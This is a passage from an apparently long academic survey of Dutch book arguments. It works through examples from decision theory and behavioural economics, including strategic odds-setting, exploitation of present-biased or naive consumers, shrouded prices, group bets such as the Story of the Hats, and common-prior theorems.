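She can't change the last term, so she does best by announcing *x* = *p*. Nobody chooses a side after hearing her number, and she has no reason to think about anyone else's opinion.

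This *scoring rule* also exposes incoherence. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and an agent gives 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 3/4 to "A or B". She would get a better score with the coherent numbers 5/12, 5/12 and 5/6, whatever happened.

| What turns out true | Total penalty for 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | Total penalty for 5/12, 5/12, 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.563 | 0.542 |
| Neither | 1.063 | 1.042 |

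De Finetti proved that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against an agent exactly when some other set of forecasts would score better than hers in every case. Schervish and colleagues extend the result to many other scoring rules that reward honesty. But forecasting raises strategic considerations that do not arise in the betting game, which Seidenfeld (2021) lists in *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules*.

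*Dutch books* (Diecidue and Wakker 2002) defines a book without requiring anyone to offer the agent bets. A book is a list of exchanges, each acceptable to the agent, in which the gambles she receives add up to less than the gambles she gives up in every possible case. In one example, a gambler at a roulette wheel with 37 numbers would rather bet $1 on any single number than not bet. Each bet brings a net gain of $35 if it wins and loses $1 otherwise. If she made all 37 bets, one would win and 36 would lose, leaving her $1 poorer whichever number came up.

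Diecidue and Wakker argue that a real gambler doesn't bet on every number because the first bet already gives her some hope of winning $35, so a second adds less. Her preferences count as inconsistent only if receiving one gamble should not change how she ranks the others. Diecidue and Wakker call this condition additivity and regard it as the core of de Finetti's principle. They prove that if an agent can rank all gambles and has a fair price for each, no Dutch book can be made against her exactly when her ranking is additive and she always prefers more money. In that case, she ranks gambles by their expected value under some set of probabilities.

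This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to know anything about the agent. But it also no longer shows that she will lose money, which was the usual reason for thinking that something was wrong with her. Diecidue and Wakker acknowledge that their Dutch book shows an internal inconsistency, "not a sure ruin to the benefit of an eager opponent", so it doesn't show that someone who rejects additivity faces sure ruin.

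### Odds as moves in a game

Border and Segal (1994), in *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability*, treat the choice of odds as a move in a game against an opponent. They agree that an odds-setter who doesn't update her odds by conditional probability can suffer a sure loss. But they point out that her odds may still fail to follow conditional probability in an *equilibrium* of the game, where neither side could do better by changing strategy alone.

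A small example, constructed for this report, shows how this can happen. An odds-setter thinks that a horse, Juniper, has a 1/2 chance of winning if the track is wet, and she will still think so after learning that it is wet. A ticket pays $100 if Juniper wins, and a ticket traded in the morning is void if the track turns out dry. Her only customer values a first ticket at $60 but a second at $55, because he dislikes having too much money on one horse. If he had sold a ticket, he would pay $65 to buy it back. The odds-setter and the customer know all of each other's valuations.

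She posts a price in the morning and, if the track is wet, a new one in the afternoon. Each time, the customer may buy one ticket, sell one or do nothing. Her best morning price is $60, and her best afternoon price depends on what he did in the morning.

| What he does in the morning at $60 | Her afternoon price if the track is wet | His total gain, by his own valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket | $55 | $0 |
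| Does nothing | $60 | $0 |
| Sells a ticket | $65 | −$5 |

He may as well buy, and she could take a cent off each price to make sure he does. On a wet track, she sells him two tickets for $115 in total, which she values at $100, so she expects to make $15. If she kept the same price all day, she could sell one ticket at $60 or two at $55, and would expect to make only $10 either way.

Her odds on Juniper have moved from 0.60 to 0.55, although her credence has stayed at 0.50. She has updated her credences by Conditionalization, but her odds have not changed in accordance with that rule. The customer would have a Dutch book if he could sell her a ticket for $60 in the morning and buy it back for $55 on a wet track, with a side bet on the weather to make his profit certain. But if he sold her a ticket in the morning, she would charge $65 in the afternoon, and he would lose $5. The Lewis–Teller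 bookmaker can rely on the agent's later price because it depends only on her credence, which his bets don't affect, whereas this customer's bets change the price he is later offered.

The odds-setter is safe because she can see the bettor's trades. A stranger who traded without her noticing could sell at $60 and buy back at $55, taking a sure $5 from her when the track is wet. That would reduce her expected profit to $10, the same as with a constant price. If the stranger could trade only half a ticket, she would still do better by changing her price and accepting the loss. A business that leaves a Dutch book open in its prices may have decided that closing it would cost more than leaving it open.

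In a later paper, *Coherent Odds and Subjective Probability* (1997), Border and Segal conclude that when people behave strategically, their betting rates are prices at which they are willing to trade, not their subjective probabilities. They think this calls into question the use of Dutch books as a foundation for decision theory. I think their conclusion does call into question arguments that start from the odds people post, but it does less damage to Armendt's claim that an incoherent agent values the same payoff in two ways. The odds-setter values every ticket at $50, whatever she charges for it. But a defender of Armendt's claim needs to know the prices at which the agent is indifferent, and an agent in a game has good reason to hide them.

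*Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* (2022) finds that market makers who update by Bayes's rule and ignore bluffing are typically open to manipulation. In its model, a market maker posts a cutoff line, such as a winning margin of six points, and takes bets on whether the result will exceed it. He knows little about the event and tries to learn from the bets. A well-informed bettor can bluff by first betting on the side he expects to lose, which moves the line in his favor.

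### Selling to someone who overweights the present

The odds-setter could charge her customer $60 because he had nowhere else to go. Competition limits how much exploiters can charge. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who mistakenly believes that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but any shop will sell him an apple at the ordinary price. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, his mistake will cost him a great deal.

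Laibson's main example is a consumer with three units to consume on day 1, two on day 2 and one on day 3, written (3, 2, 1). She gives the present full weight and every later day half weight. On day 1, she ranks her options by

ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts she consumes and the logarithm means that each extra unit in a day adds less than the one before. On day 2, she ranks what remains by ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃. She is *naive*: on day 1, she expects to go on treating days 2 and 3 equally, as she does now.

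A single seller can exploit the difference. On day 1, he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for what she has. The offer is just as good by her day-1 ranking, because it divides her later consumption equally. On day 2, she cares more about that day than the next, so she accepts 1.84 units that day and 0.92 the next in place of 1.46 on each.

| | One seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
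| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day 1 | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day 2 | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

With one seller, she ends up with less on every day, and the seller keeps about a third of a unit of her six units. To find the smallest offers she will accept, he has to know how she values consumption, how much she discounts the future, and that she is wrong about what she will want on day 2.

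The exploiter gets nothing from a *sophisticated* consumer, who knows that on day 2 she will rearrange whatever she has left so that she consumes twice as much that day as on day 3. A plan to consume equal amounts on the two days therefore doesn't appeal to her. Laibson calculates that the least she would accept on day 1 is (3, 2, 1), which is what she already has.

When sellers compete, she doesn't need such foresight. They bid against one another until a unit on one day trades for a unit on any other. She makes the same two kinds of trade, first evening out her later consumption and then undoing the change, and finishes where she began. Each trade leaves her with six units in total, so none can leave her with less than (3, 2, 1) on all three days. A seller who knows her weakness can't profit from it, because she will buy from a competitor who offers better terms.

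Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds however mistaken she is about her own future behavior, but her preferences must be *time-separable*, meaning that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on what she consumes on other days. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that when trading is costly, Dutch books become plausible, but only for people who mispredict their own behavior.

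The theorem rules out a Dutch book, but trading can still leave the consumer worse off. Suppose the same consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). In a competitive market, she again trades her way to (3, 2, 1). Her total is still six units, and no seller has gained at her expense. Yet by her rankings on all three days, she is worse off than if she had never traded. On day 1 she buys more to consume at once, and on day 2 she takes from day 3. Laibson shows that this happens to sophisticated consumers as well as naive ones. A sophisticated consumer could protect herself by buying a commitment to a fixed plan, as long as nobody later offered to release her from it.

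### Prices the customer doesn't see

Competition protects the consumer in Laibson's example because she can compare full prices. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson 2005) considers customers who overlook part of the price. In the paper's example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide, and extras such as parking and phone calls cost it nothing. Guests don't think about the extras when they book, but they end up spending $20 on them. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80, so the hotel gives back through the room rate what it earns on extras, and each guest pays $100 in total.

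A rival hotel could charge $100, include the extras and warn the public about Hilton. Guests who heard the warning could then avoid Hilton's extras by bringing a cell phone or taking a taxi. If they consider that inconvenience equivalent to paying $10, Hilton's room in effect costs them $90, which is still less than the rival's, so the warning helps them without winning the rival any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*, and it explains why hidden prices can survive even when advertising is free.

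When some guests know about the extras and avoid them, the unaware guests subsidize them. Suppose a quarter of the guests avoid the extras. Hilton must then charge $85 for the room to break even. The unaware guests pay $105 in total, including $20 for extras. The informed guests' total is $95, counting the inconvenience of avoiding the extras as $10. The honest rival at $100 attracts neither group, because the informed guests do better at Hilton and the unaware guests compare the rival's price with Hilton's $85 room price.

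If all the guests reasoned well, they would assume that a hotel hiding its prices had high ones, and hotels would do better to reveal them. The argument therefore requires enough people who don't think about the hidden part. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Laibson also describes a study of 76 iPod auctions by Brown, Hossain and Morgan. Raising the shipping fee by $1 increased the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the fee appeared only at checkout, and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page.

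A guest who pays $105 loses money because the hotel knew a price that she didn't. Under the equal-information rule, her loss is not evidence against her preferences, although it may show that she was careless.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, accept that competition protects naive customers in the simplest cases, but find many in which it doesn't. It often moves money from naive customers to sophisticated ones, as at Hilton. It also draws in people who shouldn't be buying, such as a naive customer who values the room at $90, books it at $85 and ends up paying $105. Firms also have a reason to design worse products if the design makes customers' mistakes more profitable.

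Competition sometimes fails to return the hidden profit to customers. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka consider markets that include people who have no use for the product but will take it if it comes with easy money. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank account costs $50 to run and brings in $120 in fees that its customers didn't expect. Competing banks would be willing to pay each new customer $70 to open one. But if avoiding the fees takes only $10 worth of trouble, any gift above $10 attracts people who open an account just to collect the money and never pay a fee. If there are enough of them, banks limit the gift to $10 to avoid being exploited themselves, and keep a profit of $60 on every ordinary customer.

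### Telling customers apart

A lender can also profit from what a borrower doesn't know about herself. In the credit model of Heidhues and colleagues, people choose a loan and repay it on two later dates. They give both repayments full weight when they take out the loan, but give the second less weight when the first comes due. Many of them don't expect this change. The lenders know how much self-control each borrower has and how much she believes she has.

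The following figures are our own, calculated from the model in their paper with some details filled in. Suppose that repaying *x* thousand dollars on one date is a burden of *x*²/2 thousand, so the burden grows faster than the payment, and that on the first date the borrower counts only half the burden of the second payment. If lenders compete and she knows herself, she borrows $2,000 and repays $1,000 on each date. If she overestimates her self-control, lenders offer her $3,000 with two ways to repay. She can pay $1,732 on the first date and nothing more, or $1,000 then and $2,000 later. She plans to use the first schedule. But on the first date, because she counts only half the burden of the later payment, she finds the second schedule no worse and needs only a tiny inducement to take it.

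She has received $3,000 and repaid $3,000, so the lender has made no profit and Laibson and Yariv's theorem holds. If we count both repayments in full, as she did when she borrowed, the loan leaves her $500 better off, compared with $1,000 for a loan suited to her actual self-control.

She might have wondered why anyone would lend her $3,000 and expect $1,732 back. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that all existing models of this kind assume that customers don't ask such questions, and so learn nothing about their own naivety from the offers they receive. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider the assumption a plausible starting point but say there is little evidence for it. Without it, the lender would reveal what he knows about her by making the offer.

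A lender usually can't observe a borrower's self-control or her opinion of it. Heidhues and Kőszegi explain that his options depend on how his customers differ. If they behave alike but have different beliefs about themselves, he can offer a menu of loans from which they will choose differently. If they have the same beliefs but will behave differently, they all choose the same loan, and he has to get information about them elsewhere.

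The credit model can show how much such information is worth to a lender with no competitors. In the first case, all borrowers lack self-control, but only half of them know it.

| | Amount borrowed | Planned repayment | Actual repayment | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware borrower | $1,000 | $1,000, then $1,000 | $1,000, then $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Unaware borrower | $1,500 | $1,732, then nothing | $1,000, then $2,000 | $1,500 |

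These are the most profitable loans he could make if he knew which group each borrower was in, and they bring him $1,250 per customer on average. But he earns just as much by offering both loans to everyone. Aware borrowers avoid the larger loan because they can see that they would repay $3,000. Unaware borrowers expect to repay $1,732 and consider the larger loan at least as good as the smaller one, so a dollar's discount is enough to make them choose it. If he could offer only one loan to everybody, he could earn at most $1,000 per customer. Offering both is therefore worth $250 per customer to him, and data about his customers' beliefs would add nothing.

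Now suppose that all the borrowers believe they have perfect self-control, and half of them are right. No menu can separate them. The lender's best single loan is about $1,115, with two repayment schedules. Everyone plans to pay $1,306 on the first date and $723 on the second. The disciplined half do so, while the others switch to paying $810 and then $1,620. The lender's average profit is about $1,115.

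If the lender could buy data that identified the disciplined borrowers, he would offer them the $1,000 loan and everyone else the $1,500 loan, and his average profit would rise to $1,250. He would therefore pay up to about $135 per customer for the data. Borrowers who lack self-control would have even more reason to want the same information, since a borrower who knew she would switch schedules would turn down the $1,500 loan.

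## Groups whose members bet separately

A married couple who share their money can lose it to a bookmaker just by disagreeing, even if each spouse's credences are coherent. In David Christensen's example, the husband has credence 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow, and the wife has credence 0.45. A bookmaker sells the husband a $100 bet on rain for $70 and buys the same bet from the wife for $50. If it rains, the bookmaker pays the husband $100 and collects $100 from the wife. If it doesn't, nobody owes anything. The couple are $20 poorer either way.

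The bookmaker needs to know only that one spouse's credence is above 0.7 and the other's is below 0.5. He doesn't need to know which spouse is which, because he can offer both of them the same prices, selling at $70 and buying at $50, and let each choose whether to buy or sell. If both credences are between his two prices, neither spouse bets and he loses nothing. If only one of them bets, he has an ordinary bet that he might lose.

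Rabinowicz cites a theorem by Donald Gillies. If the members of a group can each bet the group's money, a Dutch book is possible against them unless they all have the same credences. This holds even if they don't know that they disagree.

Knowing about it may not help them either. Suppose the spouses know each other's credences and the bookmaker's whole plan. The table shows what each spouse expects the couple to gain or lose on average.

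| | By the husband's credence | By the wife's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Husband buys the bet for $70 | +$5 | −$25 |
| Wife sells the bet for $50 | −$25 | +$5 |
| Both | −$20 | −$20 |

The husband thinks his wife is about to cost them $25, but he can't prevent her from betting. If he refuses his own bet, he only gives up the $5 he expects it to earn. She reasons in the same way, so both bet. They are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, although both want the couple to have as much money as possible. They could escape by agreeing that neither will bet without the other's consent, so the bookmaker must also know that they have no such agreement.

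The spouses don't have to disagree. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, a wife only suspects that her husband is too skeptical about some proposition A. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/5 chance that his credence in A is at most 1/2, and her own credence in A, conditional on his being that skeptical, is 3/4. She is in the same position as the agent who fears brainwashing, with her husband in place of her later self. The bookmaker sells her the two early bets from that example and offers the husband 10 for the later one. The couple lose 1 whether or not the husband is as skeptical as she suspects. The bookmaker has to know what she thinks about her husband's credence in A, but not what that credence is.

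### Pumping a couple

Rabinowicz describes a money pump against a couple, neither of whom has circular preferences. Suppose they own a car. The wife prefers a camper van to the car and the car to a boat, while her husband prefers the boat to the van. She swaps the car for the van, he swaps the van for the boat, and she pays $20 to get the car back. The pump works if they judge each swap separately, but backward induction would protect them.

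If the wife expects her husband to take the boat, she can foresee that payment, so she keeps the car. If he prefers the van to having the car and $20 less, he refuses the boat, and they keep the van for free. The exploiter also doesn't gain by making three offers regardless of their answers, because the wife can refuse twice and accept the van at the last offer, when it is too late for her husband to swap it for the boat.

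A simpler scheme, which is not in Rabinowicz's paper, does work against a couple with foresight. Suppose they already own the van. The exploiter asks the wife for $20 and tells her that if she refuses, he will offer her husband the boat in exchange for the van. She would rather lose $20 than have the boat instead of the van, so she pays. Both spouses would have preferred to keep the van and the $20, as they could have done by refusing both offers. The scheme depends on the wife knowing that her husband would accept the trade. If she thought he would refuse, she would keep her money.

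### The Story of the Hats

The couples lose money because they disagree, distrust each other or want different things. Bovens and Rabinowicz looked for a Dutch book against a group with none of these problems. They adapted a puzzle by Todd Ebert, in which players try to guess the colors of their own hats.

In their version, Alice, Barbara and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin decided each hat's colour, black or white. When the lights come on, each woman can see the other two hats but not her own. They share their money, and each can bet it without consulting the others. They reason well, start with the same credences and want the group to have as much money as possible. All of this is common knowledge.

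Let A be the proposition that the hats are not all the same color. It is true in six of the eight possible combinations, so in the dark everyone has credence 3/4 in it. When the lights come on, a woman who sees two hats of different colors becomes certain of A. A woman who sees two matching hats has credence 1/2, because A now depends on the color of her own hat.

| Hats | Chance beforehand | Who sees two matching hats | Credences in A |
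|---|---|---|---|
| Not all the same color | 3/4 | One woman | 1/2, 1, 1 |
| All the same color | 1/4 | All three | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

While it is still dark, the bookmaker sells the group, for $3, a bet that pays $4 if A is true. After the lights come on, he offers to buy one such bet for $2 from anyone who is willing. If several women volunteer, he picks one at random. At least one woman always has credence 1/2 and should consider $2 a fair price. So it seems he can always buy back for $2 the bet he sold for $3, and keep $1 however the hats turn out.

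The women know the bookmaker's plan from the start, and he doesn't see the hats. The example also helps to settle whose knowledge a bookmaker must match when he deals with a group. If he could use everything the women knew between them, he would know the color of every hat. He could then wait until the hats were all the same color and sell Alice a bet on A for nearly $2, which she would gladly pay. The equal-information rule should therefore bar him from using anything that even one member doesn't know. The bookmaker in the Story of the Hats follows this stricter rule, since he relies only on common knowledge.

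The bookie doesn't need to make his offers at different times either. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a version with a fourth woman, Diana, who has no hat and can't see the others' hats. The bookie sells her the bet for $3 and at the same time offers to buy one for $2 from Alice, Barbara or Carol.

### Group-Reflection

The women in the Story of the Hats violate a principle that Bovens and Rabinowicz call *Group-Reflection*, which extends Reflection from your own later credences to those of other people. If you think that some member of your group may later have a credence of at most k in a proposition, then your present credence in it, on the supposition that someone will, should also be at most k. In the dark, the women are certain that one of them will soon have credence 1/2 in A. Group-Reflection therefore requires each of them to have a credence of at most 1/2 in A now, but each has 3/4.

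The bookmaker's scheme seems to work against any group that violates the principle. Let E be the proposition that some member's later credence in X will be at most k. The bookmaker has to know that somebody in the group has a credence of at least z in E, where z is above 0, and a credence of at least y in X given E, where y is above k. With prizes of $1, he then makes these offers to the whole group:

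- Now, he sells a conditional bet on X given E for y.
- Also now, he sells a side bet on E, with a prize of y − k, for z(y − k).
- Later, he offers to buy a bet on X for k.

The bookie makes a profit of z(y − k) whether or not E is true. His profit is also the same either way in the book against one person who violates Reflection. In the Story of the Hats, z is 1, y is 3/4 and k is 1/2, so he makes 25 cents per dollar of the prize, or $1 on a $4 prize.

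The bookie doesn't have to know who has these credences, because he deals with whoever comes forward. But the equal-information rule requires every member of the group to know about the violation too. The scheme also requires somebody to accept the later offer if E is true.

### Why nobody sells

Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and considers selling the bet for $2. If A is true, the other two can see that it is and won't volunteer, so her offer would complete the sale and the group would lose $2. If A is false, the others also see two matching hats, and if they are willing to sell, the group will gain $2 whether or not she offers. Her offer can therefore hurt the group but not help it.

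This reasoning can't be the whole story, because if A is false, the others will reason as she does and nobody will sell. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, therefore treat the decision as a game. Suppose each of the others volunteers with probability p if she sees two matching hats. If Alice volunteers, the group certainly sells the bet. By her credences, it is equally likely to gain or lose $2, so she expects nothing. If she holds back, the group sells only if A is false and somebody else volunteers. Her expected gain for the group is then

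½ × 2 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = p(2 − p).

| Chance that each of the others volunteers on seeing matching hats | Group's expected gain if Alice volunteers | Group's expected gain if she holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1/2 | $0 | $0.75 |
| 1 | $0 | $1 |

If there is any chance that the others will volunteer, Alice does better not to. All three women are in the same position, so they can all follow the same strategy in equilibrium only if none volunteers. The bookmaker is then left with the bet he sold in the dark, a fair bet on which he loses $1 if A is true and makes $3 if A is false.

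In another equilibrium, every woman volunteers whatever she sees. Nobody can prevent the sale by holding back alone, so nobody has a reason to change her strategy, and the bookmaker makes his dollar. Bovens and Rabinowicz dismiss this equilibrium because it fails if there is even the slightest chance that someone doesn't volunteer by mistake. A woman who sees two different hats knows that the bet will cost the group money, so if the others might forget to volunteer, she should hold back in case they do.

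### Raising the price

The bookmaker could offer more for the second bet. At $8/3, or about $2.67, he would still make about 33 cents if he could be sure of buying it. At that price, somebody ought to volunteer to sell. If the others hold back, a woman who sees two matching hats can expect the group to gain 67 cents if she sells. But if the others are sure to volunteer when they see matching hats, she can expect the group to gain $1.33 if she holds back and only 67 cents if she volunteers.

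The women would do best to agree beforehand that only Alice may sell. If they can't talk, in equilibrium each volunteers with a probability of about 0.29 when she sees matching hats. Bovens and Rabinowicz calculate what the group can expect from the second bet, judged before the lights come on.

| What the women do on seeing matching hats | Group's expected gain |
|---|---|
| All volunteer | −$0.33 |
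| Only Alice volunteers | +$0.33 |
| Each volunteers with a probability of about 0.29 | +$0.14 |

In the last case, the bookmaker has about a 65% chance of buying the bet if the hats are all the same color, but only a 29% chance if they aren't. The first bet was fair, so he expects to lose 14 cents overall.

He cannot solve this problem by offering a price that leaves him a profit. To be certain of buying the bet when A is true, he needs the one woman who sees matching hats to volunteer, and she could be any of the three. Suppose all three are resolved to volunteer if they see matching hats, and he pays c dollars for the bet. A woman who sees matching hats expects the group to gain c − 2 dollars if she volunteers and c/2 dollars if she does not. Volunteering is at least as good only if c is 4 or more, but he makes a profit only if c is less than 3.

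So the bookmaker has to know how the members of the group think about one another. He can exploit women who ignore the others and sell whenever the price matches their own credence, but he can't count on a profit from women who have made a plan together or who, even without a plan, allow for what the others will do.

### Betting one's own money

The women would have reason to refuse even if each were betting her own money. Suppose everyone who sees matching hats volunteers. If A is true, Alice is the only volunteer, so the bookmaker is sure to pick her. If A is false, he picks her with probability 1/3. By Bayes's theorem, as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out, her credence in A, given that he buys from her, should be

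(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = 3/4.

At that credence, a $4 bet on A is worth $3, so she shouldn't sell it for $2. The bookmaker would have to pay her at least the $3 he charged for the first bet, so he would make no profit. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2009), in *A Dutch book for group decision-making?*, also conclude that a woman with credence 1/2 should not volunteer, whether she wants to maximize her own winnings or the group's.

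Alice's credence in A is still 1/2, but whether her offer leads to a sale depends on hats that neither she nor the bookmaker can see. The scheme therefore has the same defect as the one in which a clerk who has seen the coin decides which bets get through. Bovens and Rabinowicz give a simpler example. You think there is an even chance of snow tomorrow, and a friend offers to drive to town in the morning and place a bet on snow for you. If it is going to snow, the night will probably be cold and the car may not start. Your bet is therefore more likely to be placed if it is going to lose, so you shouldn't accept even odds.

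In the Hats example, however, if nobody else will volunteer, Alice learns nothing about A from a sale, and her credence in A given a sale is 1/2 after all. The argument shows only that the women can't *all* bet according to their credences, because each would then have a reason to stop.

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare this with voting. Members of an expedition must decide by majority vote whether okapis live in a forest. Okapis are hard to spot but easy to recognize, so a sighting is strong evidence and the lack of one is weak evidence. Someone who saw nothing can affect the result only if the others are evenly divided, in which case many of them probably saw an okapi, so it may be better for her to vote yes. An observer who took her vote as a report of what she saw would be mistaken, as the bookmaker is when he expects the women's offers to reveal their credences.

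### Whose opinion deserves deference

A bookmaker can still exploit some groups that violate Group-Reflection, even though the Hats book fails. If only one person could have the low credence, she has no reason to leave the sale to somebody else, and the scheme works. This is why the bookmaker can exploit the wife who suspects her husband of undue skepticism.

Bovens and Rabinowicz acknowledge that Group-Reflection is implausible anyway, because it requires people to defer to colleagues who may be irrational or badly informed. They propose a restricted version, on which you should defer to someone's later credence only if you consider her rational, think she started with the same credences as you, and expect her to have all the evidence you have now and that the other such members will have then. The women in the dark don't violate this version, since none of them will see all three hats.

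Christensen argued that if violating an absurd principle about spouses can lead to a Dutch book, such books can't support principles about one person's beliefs over time. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that the same is true of ordinary Dutch books. Suppose someone proposes that everyone should have credence 0.9 in tautologies. A person with credence 0.95 violates this rule and is open to a Dutch book, but that doesn't support the rule, because a Dutch book shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake.

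They also hold that a principle is unacceptable as it stands if someone can violate it without being open to a Dutch book. This is less convincing, because it assumes that irrationality about credences can always cost money. A better reason for the restricted principle is that a woman who sees two hats knows less than the three women know together.

### Common priors and agreed bets

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that the women started with the same credences. A theorem about betting shows when a group's present credences could have come from the same starting credences. According to Hellman (2011), Stephen Morris proved the theorem for finite cases, and Yossi Feinberg independently proved it for a wider class. Samet (1998) gives a short proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*.

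The theorem concerns a finite set of possible states, such as the eight combinations of hats. Each member can distinguish some states but not others. In each state, she has credences that depend only on what she can distinguish, and she is certain of whatever she has learned. The other terms are:

- A *prior* for a member is a probability distribution over all the states that yields her actual credences when she conditionalizes on what she learns.
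- A *common prior* is a single distribution that is a prior for every member.
- A *bet among the members* specifies what each of them gains or loses in each state, with the gains and losses adding up to zero.

A member's credences are usually consistent with many priors. Alice's require only that her own hat is equally likely to be black or white whatever she sees on the others' heads, so the others' hats can have any probabilities. Barbara's and Carol's credences impose similar requirements on their own hats, and only the distribution that gives each combination of hats a probability of 1/8 meets all three.

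According to the theorem, the members have a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them from which every member expects to gain in every state.

One half of the proof is easy. Suppose the members have a common prior and there is a bet from which everyone expects to gain in every state. Under the common prior, each member's expected gain is an average of her expected gains in the different states, so it is positive, and the total expected gain is positive too. But the members' gains and losses add up to zero in every state, so the total expected gain must be zero, which is a contradiction.

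For the other half, Samet uses geometry. He treats a distribution over the states as a point in space. A member's priors are all the weighted averages of her credences in different states, so they form a *convex* set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If two members have no prior in common, their sets don't touch, and a flat surface can separate them. That surface corresponds to a payoff for each state and a price. The expected payoff is above the price under every prior of the first member and below it under every prior of the second. The first member's credences in each state are among her priors, so she wants to buy at that price in every state. For the same reason, the second member always wants to sell.

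When a group has more than two members, Samet separates the set of all combinations of priors, one for each member, from the set of combinations in which every member has the same distribution.

The couple who disagree about rain are the simplest case. Each spouse has only one prior, and $60 lies between their valuations of a $100 bet on rain. If the husband buys the bet from his wife at that price, each expects to gain $15. The bookmaker instead takes the other side of each spouse's bet and keeps $20 of the combined $30 expected gain. An outsider can profit in the same way from any group without a common prior, by taking a little from each side of a bet the members would agree to make with each other. Conversely, if an outsider has bets that the members would accept in every state and that together make them lose, the members could share his profit among themselves, so they have no common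 prior.

This helps explain what went wrong with the Hats book. The women have a common prior, so the bookmaker can't profit for certain by buying from *everyone* who considers his price fair. If he bought from every volunteer at $2, he would make $1 when A is true, but he would buy three worthless bets and lose $3 overall when A is false. He therefore had to limit himself to one bet, which gave the women a reason to consider who else would volunteer.

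### What has to be common knowledge

The words "in every state" are essential because they make it common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Two people with a common prior can both expect to gain from a bet as long as this isn't common knowledge. Suppose Alice sees two black hats and is wearing a white one. Her credence in A is 1/2, while Barbara, who sees one black hat and one white, is certain of A. Both would initially want Alice to sell Barbara a $4 bet on A for $3. But Barbara would pay $3 only if she had seen two different hats, so Alice infers from her agreement that A is true and withdraws.

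Robert Aumann had proved a related result in 1976. If people have a common prior and their credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. So if the husband's credence of 0.75 and the wife's of 0.45 are common knowledge between them, no common prior could have led to both. A prior can be just a mathematical test of whether present credences fit together, and nobody needs to have believed it, so the couple need not have held different opinions at some earlier time.

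An outsider designing the bet needs to know how each member's credences depend on what she has learned, but not which state is actual. A member deciding whether to accept it needs to know only her own present credences and payoffs.

If the members' priors differ only slightly, an outsider can take only a limited amount from them. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman uses a number between 0 and 1 to measure how far a group is from having a common prior. If the number is 0.1 and the largest gain or loss in a bet is $100, it can't be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain $10. The number falls as the members get more information.

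Imprecise credences can protect a group too. Suppose the husband's credence in rain ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, the wife's ranges from 0.4 to 0.65, and each accepts only bets that look good across the whole range. The bookmaker can charge the husband no more than $60 and must pay the wife at least $65. Because their ranges overlap, the bookmaker can't profit.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a bet that depends on disagreement without knowing anybody's credences. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose that a trade under uncertainty should count as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would all still prefer it under some single set of probabilities. In one of their examples, two people bet a dollar each on the price of oil because one thinks a high price has probability 2/3 and the other thinks 1/3. The bet fails the second condition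 because no single probability would make both of them want it.

In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who thinks the chance is only 30%, puts up the million in return for half the profit. Their deal doesn't depend on this disagreement, because both would still accept it if Barry shared Agnes's estimate. But no single estimate would make both of the married couple's bets look good, because the husband's looks good only if the chance of rain is above 70%, and the wife's only if it is below 50%. A friend who saw the two betting slips could tell that the couple were losing money, without asking either of them about the weather.

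### Profiting from public gambles

In 1990, Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle asked what an observer could do if he saw only the gambles that players in a game publicly accept. They proposed that a player's choice commits her to certain side bets. If she chooses one action over another, she must expect to do at least as well with it. She should therefore accept a bet that pays her the difference between what her action earns and what the alternative would have earned, even though she may lose money on it, depending on what the other players do.

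Suppose Ruth and Tom each have to decide whether to set up a stall at the market or at the fair, without knowing what the other will do. Tom earns $1 more at the market wherever Ruth goes. Ruth sells lemonade, which does best near Tom's pies. If he is at the market, she earns $1 more there, and if he is at the fair, she earns $2 more at the fair. They publicly accept these side bets:

- If Ruth goes to the fair, she loses $1 if Tom is at the market and wins $2 if he is at the fair.
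- If Tom goes to the fair, he loses $1 wherever Ruth is.

Tom's bet looks foolish, but it applies only if he goes to the fair, and he has no reason to go. An observer takes Ruth's bet once and Tom's bet three times.

| Observer's gain | Tom at the market | Tom at the fair |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at the market | $0 | $3 |
| Ruth at the fair | $1 | $1 |

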